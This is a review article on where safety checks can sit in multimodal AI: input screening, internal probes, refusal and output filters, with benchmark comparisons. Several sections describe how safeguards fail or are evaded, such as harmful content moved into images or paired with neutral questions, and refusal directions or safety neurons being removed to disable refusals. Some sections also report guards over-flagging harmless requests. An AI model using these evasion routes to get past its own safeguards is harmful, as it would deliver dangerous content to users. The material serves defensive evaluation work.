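# Where to Detect Harm in Multimodal AI: Inputs, Internal Representations, Refusals or Outputs

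## How a multimodal system works and where a safety check can sit

A multimodal AI system takes in or produces images, sound or video as well as text. Examples include chat assistants that answer questions about photographs, image generators and voice assistants. To keep these systems from producing harmful material, such as instructions for a weapon or a sexual picture of a real person, the companies that run them place checks at several points between the user's request and the reply. The position of a check determines what evidence is available and what can still be prevented. An uploaded photograph can be checked early, but there is no answer yet to examine. Once the answer is finished, nearly all the evidence is available, but the system has already done the work of producing it. Researchers and companies disagree about which point deserves the most weight.

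### The path of a request

Most systems that understand images use three modules in a row. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), the report on an openly published model, describes one such system. Its vision encoder turns small patches of the picture into vectors, lists of numbers that summarise what each patch shows. Its projector, a two-layer network, takes these vectors in groups of four neighbours and maps them into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture and word vectors as a single sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before writing the first token, it processes the whole sequence in one pass, called prefill.

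Multimodal systems handle audio in much the same way. The encoder in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) produces 25 vectors for each second of audio, and a two-layer adapter again fits them to the language model. In the model described by the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), a component called the Thinker writes the text of a spoken reply, another called the Talker turns the text into audio codes, and a renderer converts the codes into a waveform frame by frame. The larger version of that model can start speaking 435 milliseconds after receiving a spoken question. Unless the operator delays the speech, the user therefore hears the start of an answer before the model has finished generating it.

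Image generators work in the other direction. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the prompt, along with any picture the user wants edited, first goes to a "condition encoder", a complete vision-language model. A diffusion transformer then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the encoded prompt. It works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels. Ordinary image classifiers need pixels, so the natural time to check the picture is after decoding. The condition encoder is an image-understanding system of the kind described first, so most of what follows applies to both.

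### Four places for a check

Published surveys and papers divide this path differently. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards for text models, distinguishes checks before, during and after the model's processing, and treats the model's own safety training separately. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) sorts the defences of vision-language models into input and output filters, safety instructions in the system prompt, safety training, and suppression of outputs at run time. Grouping checks by the evidence they use gives four placements: the raw input, the model's internal representations, the generator's own refusal, and the finished output.

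A harmless request shows how they differ. Someone uploads a photograph of an open fire and asks, "where can I put my hands to warm them quickly?" A good answer is to hold them in front of the fire at a comfortable distance, not over the flames. If the photograph showed a lukewarm radiator instead, a good answer would be to put them right on top of it.

Input checks examine what the user sent. The simplest check compares fingerprints. OpenAI, for example, matches content against hashes of known child sexual abuse material. It also runs a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn on uploads to find material nobody has catalogued. An input classifier is a separate model that judges text, images or audio before the generator acts on them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents one that returns a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories.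 It judges only text in seven of them, including hate and illicit advice. A guard model is a language or vision-language model trained to label material as safe or unsafe, and it can assess a picture and a question together. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) defines the task as labelling the prompt and the response separately, so the same guard can work at both the input and the output.

A check on the input runs before the reply exists. The fire photograph shows no injury and the question contains no threatening word, so separate checks on each would presumably pass both. A guard that receives both could connect flames, hands and haste, but would then have to guess whether the generator will answer sensibly. The operator can block the request, let it through or rewrite it. Ren and colleagues built a system that rewrites requests. A classifier assigns the request to one of 45 categories, and the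 system puts matching guidance and an instruction (block, reframe or forward) in front of the user's words. For the fire, a note to mention burns would be enough. However, the generator may not follow the instruction, even an instruction to block. LLaVA-1.5, a model without safety training, complied with 68 per cent of harmful requests without this system and still complied with 56 per cent with it.

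An internal probe reads the generator's activations, the vectors its layers compute as they process the request. In the simplest version, the score is s = w·h + b, where h is the vector at one layer and one position in the sequence, and w and b are learned from labelled examples. The system flags the request if s passes a threshold. The choice of position matters because a typical language model lets each position draw only on earlier ones, and the picture usually comes before the question. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) changed the question but kept the image, and found that the vectors at the image positions stayed exactly the same in both models they examined. A probe at those positions could detect fire in the picture but not what the user asks about it. The last token of the prompt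 is the first position that depends on both the picture and the whole request, so it is the first place to look for compositional harm, which arises only when individually harmless parts combine.

A probe at that last token runs before there is any reply to check, but probing can continue as the model writes. Alibaba AAIG's *PGuard* (2026) attaches a small classifier to several layers of a model whose weights stay fixed. It gives one verdict before the reply begins and another as each token appears, and the operator chooses whether a flag leads to a report, an interruption or an attempt to steer the text. If the answer about the fire began safely and then turned harmful, such a check could in principle stop it midway.

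Refusal is the generator's own decision not to do what the user asked. The generator can base this decision on the full request and any reasoning it has done about it, but it has neither the finished output nor a judgment from any other model or person. It has the widest choice of actions, since it can decline or give a safe completion, a response that helps as far as policy allows. For the fire, a safe completion is the good answer with a brief note about distance, and a flat "I can't help with that" would be an over-refusal. A diffusion model on its own maps a prompt to a picture and can't refuse in words, so in image systems the decision has to come from a language model ahead of it or from a single model that generates both text and images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" whose model has learned to turn adversarial requests into safe ones before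 generating an image.

The output filter comes last and judges the generated text, image or sound before the user receives it. It no longer has to predict what the generator will do, but it may lack context. A filter that receives only the answer cannot tell whether "put them right on top" refers to the radiator, where it is fine, or the fire, where it is dangerous. At this stage, the filter can only withhold the output. Ren and colleagues object that such methods intervene only after the model has produced unsafe text, though this matters less if nobody has read it yet. When answers are streamed, the filter has to check them as fast as they are generated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents ResponseGuard, a small guard that screens an answer sentence by sentence and can stop it before the end.

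A commercial product can check for harm at several points. In Google Cloud's image service, according to its documentation, a filter may block the prompt, the model may refuse, or a filter may withhold the finished image. The service returns a reason when it blocks a prompt, a code such as IMAGE_SAFETY when it withholds an image, and usually an ordinary text reply with the status STOP when the model refuses. A developer who counts only the filter codes would miss the refusals.

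### Perception, reasoning and output as labels

Safety checks do not map neatly onto perception (the input check), reasoning (the probe and the refusal) and output (the last check), though the labels are convenient. A guard at the input may itself reason at length. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, trained one to write out its reasoning before it labels text, images, video or audio. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a reasoning model that monitors both the inputs to the image generator and the pictures that come out. The card also uses the term "upstream refusals" for policy checks that a language model runs before the request reaches the generator. These are effectively input checks, since the generator takes no part in the decision.

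Even a guard that reasons may make little use of the image. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that a reasoning guard directed almost none of its attention to the image when it issued its verdict. Attention is an imperfect measure of what a model uses, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a guard uses an image just because it has access to it.

Perception and reasoning are even harder to separate inside the generator. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one image and red in the other. They asked three models whether a request was safe given the image, and used a separate question to test whether the models could make out the changed detail. In 78 cases a model judged an unsafe image safe, and in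 61 of those it still answered the question about the detail correctly. Most of the failures therefore came after perception, at least on this small set.

The researchers then copied internal vectors from the safe run into the unsafe one, layer by layer, to find which positions carried the information behind the model's verdict. These were the changed region in early layers, the text after the image in middle layers, and the final token from a point between 54 and 70 per cent of the way through the model. When a model had detected the hazard but still missed the danger, the signal mostly did not pass from the image to the text. A probe of internal representations can therefore provide different kinds of evidence depending on the layer and position: a trace of the fire, a partial judgement about hands near it, or something close to the model's verdict.

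### Measuring a check

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, and a single check sorts them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Check blocks | Check passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check catches, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. The miss rate is the remaining 20 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the check blocks, 38 of 950, or 4 per cent. Precision is the share of blocked cases that are harmful, 40 of 78, or about 51 per cent. If the fire question is among the 38, it lowers precision and raises the false positive rate but does not affect recall.

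Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. If only 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, the same check catches 4 of them and blocks about 40 harmless ones. Precision drops to about 9 per cent, although recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Test sets often contain far more harmful material than real traffic does, so precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in a deployed product. Recall and the false positive rate are somewhat better guides, provided the test cases resemble real ones. Most checks return a score, and the operator picks the threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, so a recall figure is close to meaningless without the false positive rate.

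Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain harmful output. It measures the whole system, since Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it gets past the safeguard and the model then produces the harmful content. If all 50 harmful requests in the table are deliberate attacks, and the generator refuses 6 of the 10 that the check passes, the attack success rate is 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, while the check's miss rate is still 20 per cent.

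Recall figures for output checks and input classifiers also usually have different denominators, so they don't measure the same thing. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 reports recall over pictures that a grader found to violate policy, which excludes every request that the generator had already turned into something harmless. An input classifier's recall is normally calculated over harmful requests, regardless of what the generator would have produced from them.

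### Where the views part

Ren and colleagues are among those who favour checking the input, arguing that such checks are light, easy to update and able to stop a bad request before the generator produces anything. Supporters of internal probes argue that the generator has already computed a rich representation of the request, much of which a second model would have to compute again. Those who favour refusal and safe completion respond that only the generator can give a partly helpful reply, while a filter can only allow or block. Others favour checking the output because harm reaches the user through it, so a check there does not need to predict what the generator will do.

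These views differ in four respects. The first is evasion, meaning how easily someone who is trying can get harmful material past the check. The second is wrongful blocking of requests like the one about the fire. The third is overhead, which Wang and colleagues measure as the average response time the safeguard adds and the extra memory it occupies. The fourth is independence, meaning whether the misses of checks used together are unrelated. The check in the table misses 10 of the 50 harmful requests. If a second check, also with 80 per cent recall, is added and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, about 2 requests get past both. If it misses the same requests, all 10 do.

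## The case for screening images and audio before the model sees them

Some material is unacceptable whatever the user asks about it, so a filter can block it without interpreting the question or predicting the answer. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload sexual abuse images of children and ask ChatGPT for a detailed description. OpenAI's checks on uploads stop the model from complying, and the company bans the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. A filter that received only the description might misclassify it as fiction.

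Supporters of input screening add two practical points. If the check runs first, a blocked request uses none of the generator's compute, not even for prefill. And because the classifier is a separate program, the operator can test it on labelled files, adjust its threshold or replace it without retraining the generator, which could change its answers to other users. How far these points hold depends on the type of check.

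### Matching known files

Fingerprint matching requires almost no understanding of the picture. A program reduces each uploaded image to a short code, called a perceptual hash, that reflects its coarse pattern of light and dark. Meta's PDQ, one of the tools in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, produces a 256-bit code. The program compares this code with those of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reports a match if two codes differ in only a few positions. Because a perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, it can still identify a known image, as OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* explains. An ordinary cryptographic hash would miss these altered copies because it changes completely when a single pixel changes.

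An operator needs both the matching program and a list, which often come from different organisations. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offer lists. NCMEC also runs Take It Down, where people can submit fingerprints of intimate pictures of themselves from before they turned 18. OpenAI says in a letter on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website that it applies the Take It Down filter to image uploads in all its products, except for customers who meet strict conditions for an exemption.

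Matching cannot find a picture that nobody has catalogued, and image generators can produce new ones without limit. Specialised classifiers can detect some of these pictures, but they make mistakes, so Google's classifier ranks files for human review. General-purpose moderation cannot replace these specialised tools. In OpenAI's moderation service, for example, the category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

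Testing is also harder for this material. Possessing or creating it is illegal in the United States, and OpenAI points out that this rules out using it to probe a model's defences, even in simulated form. So although a separate classifier is generally easy to test, it is hardest to test on the material where the case for blocking at the input is strongest.

### Classifying new images

For most other harms there is no list to match against, so the check has to generalise. Many image classifiers begin with an encoder that turns the whole picture into one vector z, called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar vectors. A small network then learns to separate harmful from harmless examples. In the simplest case, it computes a weighted sum of the entries of z, much as an internal probe does with a model's activations, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. CLIP-type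 encoders allow a second method, because they are trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The operator can write a description of a forbidden category, encode it, and measure the angle between its vector and the picture's.

These classifiers need little compute, but each reliably detects only some kinds of harm. *SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine existing systems on six sets of images, each devoted to one kind of harm. A detector from the research group LAION was right on 85 per cent of the pornography set and none of the weapons set. Q16, which also uses CLIP embeddings, was right on 67 per cent of the weapons set but under 7 per cent of the pornography set. Even Microsoft's commercial Azure service was right on 88 per cent of the pornography set and none of the weapons set. An operator who wants broad coverage would have to run several such classifiers,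 and each would add some false positives.

SafeVision, built by Xu and colleagues, replaces the small network with a vision-language model of 8 billion parameters. It takes an image and a written policy that defines the forbidden categories, and returns a label with or without an explanation. To train it, the researchers searched 400 million web images with a classifier and kept those that four vision-language models all assigned to the same harmful category. They then alternated between training the model and using it to help clean the data.

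SafeVision reached 92.0 per cent accuracy on VisionHarm-T, which has ten categories, compared with 83.4 per cent for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. On VisionHarm-C, a set of 2,863 pictures that its creators labelled by hand, SafeVision scored 91.3 per cent and GPT-4o scored 75.8 per cent. But Xu and colleagues, who developed SafeVision, also built both test sets. On UnsafeBench, which came from another group, SafeVision led by only about one point, with 71.4 per cent against 70.3 per cent.

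A written policy is also easier to update, since the operator can add a category by describing it. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight categories absent from the training data, including gambling and cults, and gave each model four written examples. SafeVision did about as well as general models and much better than other specialised guards.

Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the same content is acceptable under one set of rules and forbidden under another. Its best guard gave the right verdict in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. When a new rule prohibited something that the default policy allowed, the guard enforced it only 57 per cent of the time. Operators can change the policy in minutes, but they would still have to test whether the guard follows each new rule, and perhaps retrain it for the most important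 ones.

### Screening sound

Transcribing audio and running a text classifier on the transcript works when the harm is in the words, but the transcript leaves out who is speaking and every sound that isn't speech. A sexual sentence spoken by a child could pass for an adult's. If a false claim is made in a politician's cloned voice, the transcript doesn't show whose voice was imitated. A recording of gunfire or screaming contains almost nothing to transcribe.

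*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a guard with two parallel paths. The first, SoundGuard, works on the waveform. An encoder designed to tell speakers apart turns the recording into a vector, and a small network uses the vector to give each cue on a long list a score between 0 and 1. The cues include a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and events such as gunfire, sounds of distress and forced entry.

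On the second path, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the recording, and a small language model called TextGuard labels the transcript "safe" or assigns it to one of fifteen risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm. Speech recognisers make errors, so the researchers converted training texts into synthetic speech and back into text to expose TextGuard to typical transcription mistakes. This raised its accuracy on spoken clips from 90.2 to 93.6 per cent.

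A set of rules then combines the two paths. Let s_k be the score for sound cue k and c_l the score for content risk l. Rule r applies if

s_k ≥ τ_k for every cue k in S_r, and c_l ≥ τ_l for every risk l in C_r,

where S_r and C_r are the cues and risks that the rule mentions and each τ is a threshold. One rule might require a child's voice and sexual content together, so that neither triggers it alone. A rule about gunfire can leave C_r empty. The rules stand in order of priority, and each leads to an action such as allowing the clip, blocking it or sending it for review. The operator can edit them without retraining either path. A voice-cloning service could even run SoundGuard alone, to check whose voice a customer has uploaded.

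To test the guard, Kang and colleagues created AudioSafetyBench, based on the published policies of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. It contains 13,535 English clips, and the researchers translated 1,350 examples into each of 16 other languages. They also included harmless clips with misleading cues, such as sirens in films. Three annotators reviewed the clips, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed.

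AudioGuard was compared with general audio-language models, which received the recording and a prompt asking them to identify the speaker and judge the content. An answer on a spoken clip counted as correct only if both parts were right. The table gives percentage accuracy for AudioGuard and the two strongest of these models. The last column covers clips from tests of ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator.

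| | Speech | Non-speech sounds | ElevenLabs clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall: AudioGuard | 83.2 | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| Overall: Gemini 3 | 35.7 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| Overall: GPT-Audio | 28.9 | 72.0 | 40.0 |
| Words only: TextGuard | 93.6 | – | 95.9 |
| Words only: Gemini 3 | 93.4 | – | 90.2 |
| Sound only: SoundGuard | 83.2 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Sound only: Gemini 3 | 35.7 | 57.3 | 73.2 |

Gemini 3 judges the words of the speech clips as well as TextGuard does, so the large gap in the first column comes from the voice. To get the voice right, a judge had to name the public figure or answer "Child" or "Unknown Speaker". This is easier for SoundGuard, which learned a fixed list of names, than for a general assistant, whose developer may have trained it not to identify people by voice. The result is good evidence that a dedicated component helps identify speakers, but weaker evidence that general models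 are poor judges of harmful audio.

Some of the figures also conflict. A system cannot get both parts right more often than it gets one of them right, yet AudioGuard's overall score on the ElevenLabs clips is ten points above SoundGuard's. For non-speech sounds only the sound judgement counts, so Gemini 3's two scores in that column should be equal, but they differ by almost 18 points. AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 on these sounds is therefore either 13 or 30 points, depending on which score is used. The direction of the results is probably right, but the exact margins are unreliable.

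Kang and colleagues kept a harmful clip only if ordinary transcript-based moderation had failed to flag it. The benchmark therefore shows that such harms exist but not how common they are among real uploads. On four other test sets, one of which Kang and Li helped create, AudioGuard still beat the best general model, but by only one to six points.

The guard's thresholds would need to be set carefully. With all of them at 0.5, its average accuracy on the three parts of AudioSafetyBench was 87 per cent, but this fell to 36 per cent at 0.1 and 40 per cent at 0.9. Background noise lowered its score on the speech clips by about four points. TextGuard was tuned only on English, and its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.86 in English, 0.69 in Spanish and 0.56 in Hindi, but it improved on the untuned model in all 17 languages.

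Screening the waveform alone also has limits. A child's voice is harmless in nearly every recording, and a scream may come from a film. SoundGuard's labels cover a speaker's identity, but they don't show whether a politician's voice is a clone, a parody or a genuine broadcast. They also don't cover a private person whose voice an acquaintance has copied. Checking the transcript can resolve some of these cases, such as a child's voice paired with sexual words, but it often doesn't show what the user intends to do with the recording.

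### What the user wants done with the material

The main objection to input screening in general is that it judges content without considering the request that came with it. A hateful meme may arrive with a request to explain why it is offensive or to make ten more like it, and a classifier that receives only the picture has to give both the same verdict. Blocking the meme denies an explanation to the teacher or moderator who sent the first request, while allowing it means the decision has to be made elsewhere.

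Defenders of input screening reply that the classifier can read the request too. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that can be instructed to judge the image alone, the image with the request, or the image, request and answer together. The first two checks can run before the generator starts. Judging the image with the request also covers requests written inside the image, which a text-only guard would miss.

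Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a guard of this kind. It takes text and images and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories involved. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a generator whose layers each have one shared block and sixteen specialised ones. The developers removed the specialised blocks and trained the remaining 12 billion parameters on labelled examples, with about three text-only examples for every one with images.

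GuardReasoner-Omni writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhu and colleagues first trained it to imitate reasoning that larger models had written for 181,000 examples. They then applied reinforcement learning to the examples on which its answers varied between attempts. The reward was half a point for labeling the request correctly and half for labeling the response correctly, with a deduction for length only if both labels were right. The model therefore learned to be brief on cases it could solve, with no penalty for longer reasoning on the others.

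In its developers' tests on detecting harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-Omni scored an F1 of 92 out of 100 on images, 86 on audio, 82 on text and 81 on video. Llama Guard 4 scored 39 on the same image sets. But four of the five image test sets come from collections that also supplied training data for GuardReasoner-Omni, so the 92 is a generous estimate.

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent test that includes SIUO, a set of examples whose harm comes from the combination of image and text. A guard that judges the image and text separately should miss all of them. On average, the fifteen models tested detected 39 per cent. The best, GuardReasoner-Omni, detected 73 per cent, which supports the claim that an input check can detect such harm.

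However, GuardReasoner-Omni also flagged 21 per cent of ordinary questions about images, 37 per cent of ordinary voice questions and 47 per cent of ordinary questions about videos. When the researchers paired harmless pictures with harmless instructions that used wording common in attacks, it flagged 74 per cent of the pairs. OmniGuard-7B, a guard built from the same base model, flagged only 3 per cent of the ordinary image questions, but its recall on SIUO was 8 per cent. Some of GuardReasoner-Omni's success on SIUO therefore probably reflects a general tendency to flag inputs, although it still missed most of a set of harmful videos without text, where its recall was 8 per cent.

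Reading the conversation helps some guards more than others. *SingGuard* compares guards' average F1 scores on six image-only sets and on eight sets where the guard judges the image, request and answer together.

| | Image alone | Image with conversation |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-8B | 91 | 91 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 86 | 65 |
| LLaVAShield | 83 | 88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81 | 83 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66 | 50 |

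The two columns use different test sets, so a drop in score from left to right doesn't prove that context worsens performance. The change in ranking is more informative. GuardReasoner-VL ranks second on images alone but fourth when the conversation matters, so a good score at recognising harmful pictures is a poor guide to how well a model judges requests. SingGuard's developers reported its leading scores themselves, and they trained it on other portions of several of these datasets.

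Requests are hard to judge partly because they are short. Microsoft's page for *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, the predecessor of Llama Guard 4, reports that the model judged requests less accurately than responses, and attributes this to ambiguity. Its example is the question "how do I buy this" next to an image. A guard model can identify what "this" refers to and still not know why the user is asking. The Llama Guard 4 documentation hosted by NVIDIA reports that, in internal tests of a whole system, screening inputs reduced violations more than screening outputs did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

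### What reading the request costs

A guard that reads the request is much less simple than the input screening described earlier. A human reviewer can confirm a fingerprint match by comparing two files, but can't check a guard's verdict that way because it comes from billions of parameters. The Llama Guard 4 documentation also warns that adversarial inputs may alter the model's verdicts. Such guards add more delay than a small classifier, and they are harder to test because the tests must cover combinations of images and requests. A thousand images and a thousand requests make a million pairs, and the benchmark results above suggest that performance on images and requests separately does not predict performance on the pairs.

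The other drawback is that the guard may not be independent of the generator. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 shares its vision encoder and tokenizer with Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, the generators it is meant to protect. If that encoder represents a picture badly, the error can mislead both the guard and the generator. A simple classifier can also share an encoder with the generator, but fingerprint matching does not use one.

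Operators can reduce the overlap by choosing a guard from a different model family. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, released in March 2026, builds on Google's Gemma 3 and checks a prompt and an image together. It wrongly flagged 0.1 to 5.8 per cent of inputs in three sets of ordinary diagrams, documents and exam questions. It was right only 56 per cent of the time on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests that rely on images.

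Different guards make at least somewhat different errors. *SafeAtlas-VL* gave the same requests to Llama Guard 4, GuardReasoner-VL and the text-only Qwen3Guard, and the three often disagreed. It sorted the combinations of verdicts into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe, and found on separately labelled data that the share of harmful cases rose with each level. An operator could use such a scale to block only the requests that all the guards flag and pass the disputed ones to a later check, but it would have to run all three guards on every request.

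## The case for reading the model's internal representations

Internal probes can save a guard model from repeating the generator's work, but their supporters' main argument is about harm the generator detects and doesn't act on. They argue that the generator often encodes that an image, a video or a sound is harmful, in the sense that a small classifier can recover this from its activations, yet often complies anyway. If both claims are true, the operator would do better to read the encoded signal and act on it directly than to wait for the generator to refuse.

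### What an internal probe computes

A probe's weighted sum of activations, w·h + b, becomes an estimate p of the probability of harm once a logistic function has turned it into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

To train the probe, a developer runs the generator on labelled requests, stores h for each, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the harmful ones and low for the harmless ones. The generator does not change. If h has 4,000 entries, the probe has 4,001 numbers to learn, compared with billions in a guard model. To set the threshold, the developer can score a separate set of harmless requests and pick the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed.

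Probes for combined harm usually read the last token of the prompt, but they tend to work best at layers well before the end of the network. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained probes at four depths to pick out the one harmful combination in groups of four image-request pairs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe at layer 11 succeeded in 96 per cent of groups and the one at layer 35, just before the output, in 83 per cent. In the smaller SmolVLM2, the rate fell from 93 to 56 per cent. This may be because the last layers mostly prepare the next word, and the first word of a reply need not reflect the danger in a picture.

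A related tool is the refusal direction, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* introduced for text models in 2024. The researcher averages the activations of two groups of requests, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1:

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The score of a new request is r·h, which is again a weighted sum. But a probe's weights are trained to minimise errors, so the probe can discount entries of h that vary for unrelated reasons. The direction r is just a difference between averages and isn't adjusted for that variation. However, r has a causal role in refusal that a probe's weights may lack. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing the direction from a model's activations disabled refusals, and that adding it made models refuse harmless instructions.

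The score's meaning depends on which two groups of prompts are compared. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its refusal direction from averages over 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, so the direction is close to a harmfulness probe. Other researchers compare requests that the model refused with requests that it did not, which measures how near the model is to refusing. The argument for probes rests on the claim that harmfulness and nearness to refusal can differ.

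### Reading the picture alone or the whole request

Some developers attach the classifier to the visual pathway. *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with LLaVA-1.5 to create SafeLLaVA. It adds one learnable vector to those that represent the patches of the image. This vector passes through the vision encoder and the language model with the others, gathering information from them, and a two-layer network uses it to predict a category of harm. Given a picture of a credit card and a question about how to use it, the network predicted "identity data exposure" with 99.2 per cent confidence. The added vector also influences the reply, so SafeLLaVA modifies the generator as well as probing it. *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024) had already combined trainable safety tokens with a classifier on a model's visual features.

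The sibling model SafeQwen2.5-VL illustrates the limits of this position. When Zhu and colleagues compared it with their own guard, GuardReasoner-Omni, SafeQwen2.5-VL scored an F1 of 85 on UCF-Crime, a set of videos without text, but only 37 on a set that pairs videos with requests. Their guard scored 90 and 91. The two sets differ in other ways too, but a classifier that cannot use the request would probably score lower on the second set.

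Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, probe a later state. They studied three older vision-language models and found that the components with most influence on refusals lay in relatively early layers. Harmful and harmless inputs separated most clearly around the middle. On their reading, the model settles whether a request is safe before it has properly understood it. Their remedy carries the later understanding back. At each position they replace the earlier vector h_s with its projection onto the middle-layer vector h_f:

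h_s ← (h_s·h_f / h_f·h_f) h_f

A logistic regression takes as input the scores the model gives to each possible first token of its reply. If the regression's output is above 0.5, the system refuses before generation starts.

With about 330 training examples, this method lowered the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 from 98 to 0.6 per cent on MM-SafetyBench and from 93 to 5 per cent on VLGuard. An ordinary probe without the projection was almost as accurate on MM-SafetyBench (97 per cent against 99) but much less accurate on VLGuard (59 per cent against 94). The projection therefore seems to matter mainly where the cases are harder to separate.

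### Recognition without refusal

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested both premises on video. They gave six open models harmful videos from three benchmarks and varied the question. When the question was openly harmful, the models refused in 53 per cent of cases and produced harmful output in 36 per cent. When the question sounded harmless but concerned the same topic, refusals fell to 14 per cent and harmful output rose to 48 per cent.

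The models could usually tell what the videos showed. They averaged between 81 and 96 per cent accuracy on questions about whether a scene was indoors, whether it contained a weapon or physical contact, and how many people were in it. A model can detect a weapon without recognising harm, so the researchers also asked the models to identify the harmful intent behind 300 of the videos. The answers at least partly matched a reference in 90 per cent of cases. That is a lenient standard, but failing to recognise intent in one case out of ten is not enough to explain harmful output in almost half.

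The researchers then computed a refusal direction from requests each model had refused and requests it had not. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless question scored lower on this direction than harmful text alone. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, for example, the average score was 42 for harmful text, −8 for harmless text, and 11 for the harmful video with a harmless question, so the video moved the model only a short way towards refusing.

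The refusal scores are rough, and in Qwen2-VL, at least, they do not track refusals closely. When the questions came without a video, the model refused 91 per cent of the harmless ones and 83 per cent of the harmful ones, yet its refusal score was lower for the harmless ones. Perhaps many of those refusals were only replies that there was no video to discuss.

*V-DEAL* also reports that harmful output fell below 1 per cent on average when a system prompt told the models to examine the video and to refuse whenever they were unsure. This suggests that the models had the information they needed. But *V-DEAL* tested the prompt only on harmful videos, where a model that refused everything would have scored just as well. Qwen2.5-VL's results are better evidence, because it refused only 37 per cent of the requests and answered nearly all the others safely.

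Still images show a similar dependence on text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, took 472 harmful requests that models usually refuse as plain text. They presented each one as a picture of the activity or as words written in a picture, with a neutral request to list the steps of whatever the image showed. Across ten models, refusal rates ranged from 10 to 93 per cent for the pictures of activities and from 62 to 100 per cent for the written words. The table gives refusal rates in per cent for five of the models.

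| | Harmful request, no image | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful words in picture | Unrelated safe question, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 | 17.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 57.8 | 89.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 | 17.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 10.4 | 61.7 | 3.5 |

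The last column measures over-refusal, so low numbers are good. If someone attaches a violent picture to an unrelated, harmless question, the model should normally answer the question. Li and colleagues cite these low rates as a sign that harmful images alone rarely trigger refusals. That is accurate, but it isn't evidence of a safety failure. The two columns for the neutral request are more relevant to the argument, but they record only whether the model refused, not whether it recognised the picture or whether its answer was dangerous. *V-DEAL* is therefore the better evidence that recognition and refusal don't always occur together, while the image study shows how much more readily models refuse in response to written words than to images.

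Li and colleagues also looked for the neurons that drive refusals. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average over safe requests and measured how much this lowered the probability that the model would open its reply with a refusal. They confirmed between 48 and 130 such neurons per model for text, about 0.01 per cent of the total, and between zero and nine for images. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures paired with a neutral request by 20 points. Refusals of pictures therefore depend partly on neurons found using text alone. Disabling the image neurons had no consistent effect.

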